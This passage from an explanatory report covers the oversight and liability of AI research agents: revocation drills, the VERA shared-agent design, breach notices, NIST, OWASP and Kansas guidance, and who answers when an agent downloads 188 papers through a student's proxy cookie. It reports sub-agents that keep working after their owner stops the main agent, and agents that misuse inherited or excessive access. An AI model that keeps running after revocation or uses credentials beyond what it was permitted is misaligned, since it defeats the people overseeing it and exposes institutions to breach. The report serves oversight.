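A change of model is also a reason to review an agent's authority. Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't keep its authority after a significant change merely because its identity stays the same. An agent that behaved well in March may run on a different model by June, with the same name and token, and newer models haven't been safer in every respect.

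An agent's owner needs to rehearse revocation before anyone depends on it. She stops the agent, cancels its tokens and sessions, and checks that a new request fails. She also has to look for work that continues after the agent stops. Zhou and Zhang warn that a sub-agent can keep working after the main agent's plan changes, and that saved results can remain after access to their source ends.

Shared agents are harder to oversee. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority remains. If the student and her supervisor had both authorised the lab's agent and she withdrew her permission, the agent would keep running on his. This is sensible for the lab, but she might believe she had switched the agent off.

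If a credential leaks or an agent breaks the licence, the institution should tell the service. A useful notice covers:

- which credential was involved, and when;
- what the agent took, and where the copies went;
- what the institution has cancelled, and what it still doesn't know.

For journals, the student should go to the library first, because the library has the contract and may already have received a complaint. For restricted data, the data-use agreement determines whom she must tell and how soon.

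A library that knows about misuse takes a risk if it stays silent for fear that the publisher will cut it off. Elsevier's Swiss licence, for example, stops protecting a library that lets misuse continue after learning of it. Early notice also lets the service cancel tokens that the institution can't cancel itself.

### Official guidance at the end of 2026

No official US standard yet covers all of this for agents. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues is a draft that proposes a project. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project should produce a practical guide based on a demonstration in NIST's laboratories with commercially available technology. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still describes the project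 as planned.

In the meantime, NIST has been publishing blog posts that explain its thinking but impose no duties. Its post on consent fatigue appeared in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October.

On 15 September, NIST and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026; Jadhav, 2026). The guidelines advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026). They matter for agents because agents use the same kinds of token as other software. However, they are recommendations, and they address federal cloud systems, which a university library's systems usually are not.

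OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes identity and privilege abuse in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entry covers agents that misuse inherited or excessive access, so it applies well to the student's proxy cookie. Otsuka and colleagues rate both this list and NIST's concept paper as "directional", meaning that the ideas are sound but lack instructions for implementing them, although OWASP does offer ways to reduce each risk. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign counterparts is also advice, and no organisation breaks the law merely by departing from it.

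The University of Kansas advisory recommends using Microsoft Copilot Studio with a university account for work that needs an agent, and says IT should review custom agents for internal use before deployment. It also says users should give an agent the minimum access it needs, watch it closely, and stop it at once if it opens unexpected sites or handles sensitive data. Research on human subjects or identifiable data needs approval from the university's ethics board.

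Staff can realistically monitor a seven-minute download closely, but not an agent that reads papers all night. Taken literally, the Kansas advice would rule out much of what people want agents for. A university that expects staff to leave agents running needs to specify what the agents may do unattended, or staff will decide for themselves.

The binding rules are the laws on computer misuse, copyright and personal data, along with the library's licences, the data-use agreements and the terms of each account. These rules are mostly older and don't mention oversight of agents. Employers can also enforce their own policies. Voluntary guidance can become binding if a contract or a funder requires it, and a court might consider it when deciding whether an institution took reasonable care.

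### Who answers for a breach

Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. Responsibility therefore depends on ordinary law and on what the parties promised each other.

In the case of the 188 papers, the publisher would turn to the university, because the university is its customer. Whether the university should blame the student depends on what she could have known. If the library had published a clear rule that software must use the API, and she still gave the agent her proxy cookie, the mistake is mainly hers. If the rule appeared only in a contract she had never seen, the library is more at fault.

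The agent's maker has some responsibility too, though it usually has no contract with the publisher. Anthropic's help page describes the order in which Claude Science tries its routes, so a user who fills in the proxy fields can learn beforehand what will happen. A maker would bear much more responsibility if it hid such a fallback, or if its software leaked a key the user had stored correctly. Whether the university could recover any money would depend on the maker's terms and local law.

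When data is restricted, researchers can share less of the blame with others, because they have personally promised to protect it. The custodian may also hold the institution responsible, as UK Biobank did when it banned institutions along with investigators. A supervisor who told a student to use an unapproved agent should be held responsible for that instruction, even if the student typed the password.

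It would be unfair to blame the student mainly for clicking "approve" on request 213. Anthropic's experiment suggests that most people would have done the same, and an institution that relies on such clicks gets little protection from them, only someone to blame. It is fairer to hold her responsible for choices she had time to consider, such as the plan and the credentials she gave the agent.

The maker and the institution also decide how often the student gets to make such choices. Anthropic changed its default in October, so users of its apps see fewer approval requests. An administrator can set a different default for a whole organisation's Claude Code, so a university that supplies the software can choose how much its staff must approve. If the student pays for her own subscription, the university has no such control, but the publisher will still complain to the library.
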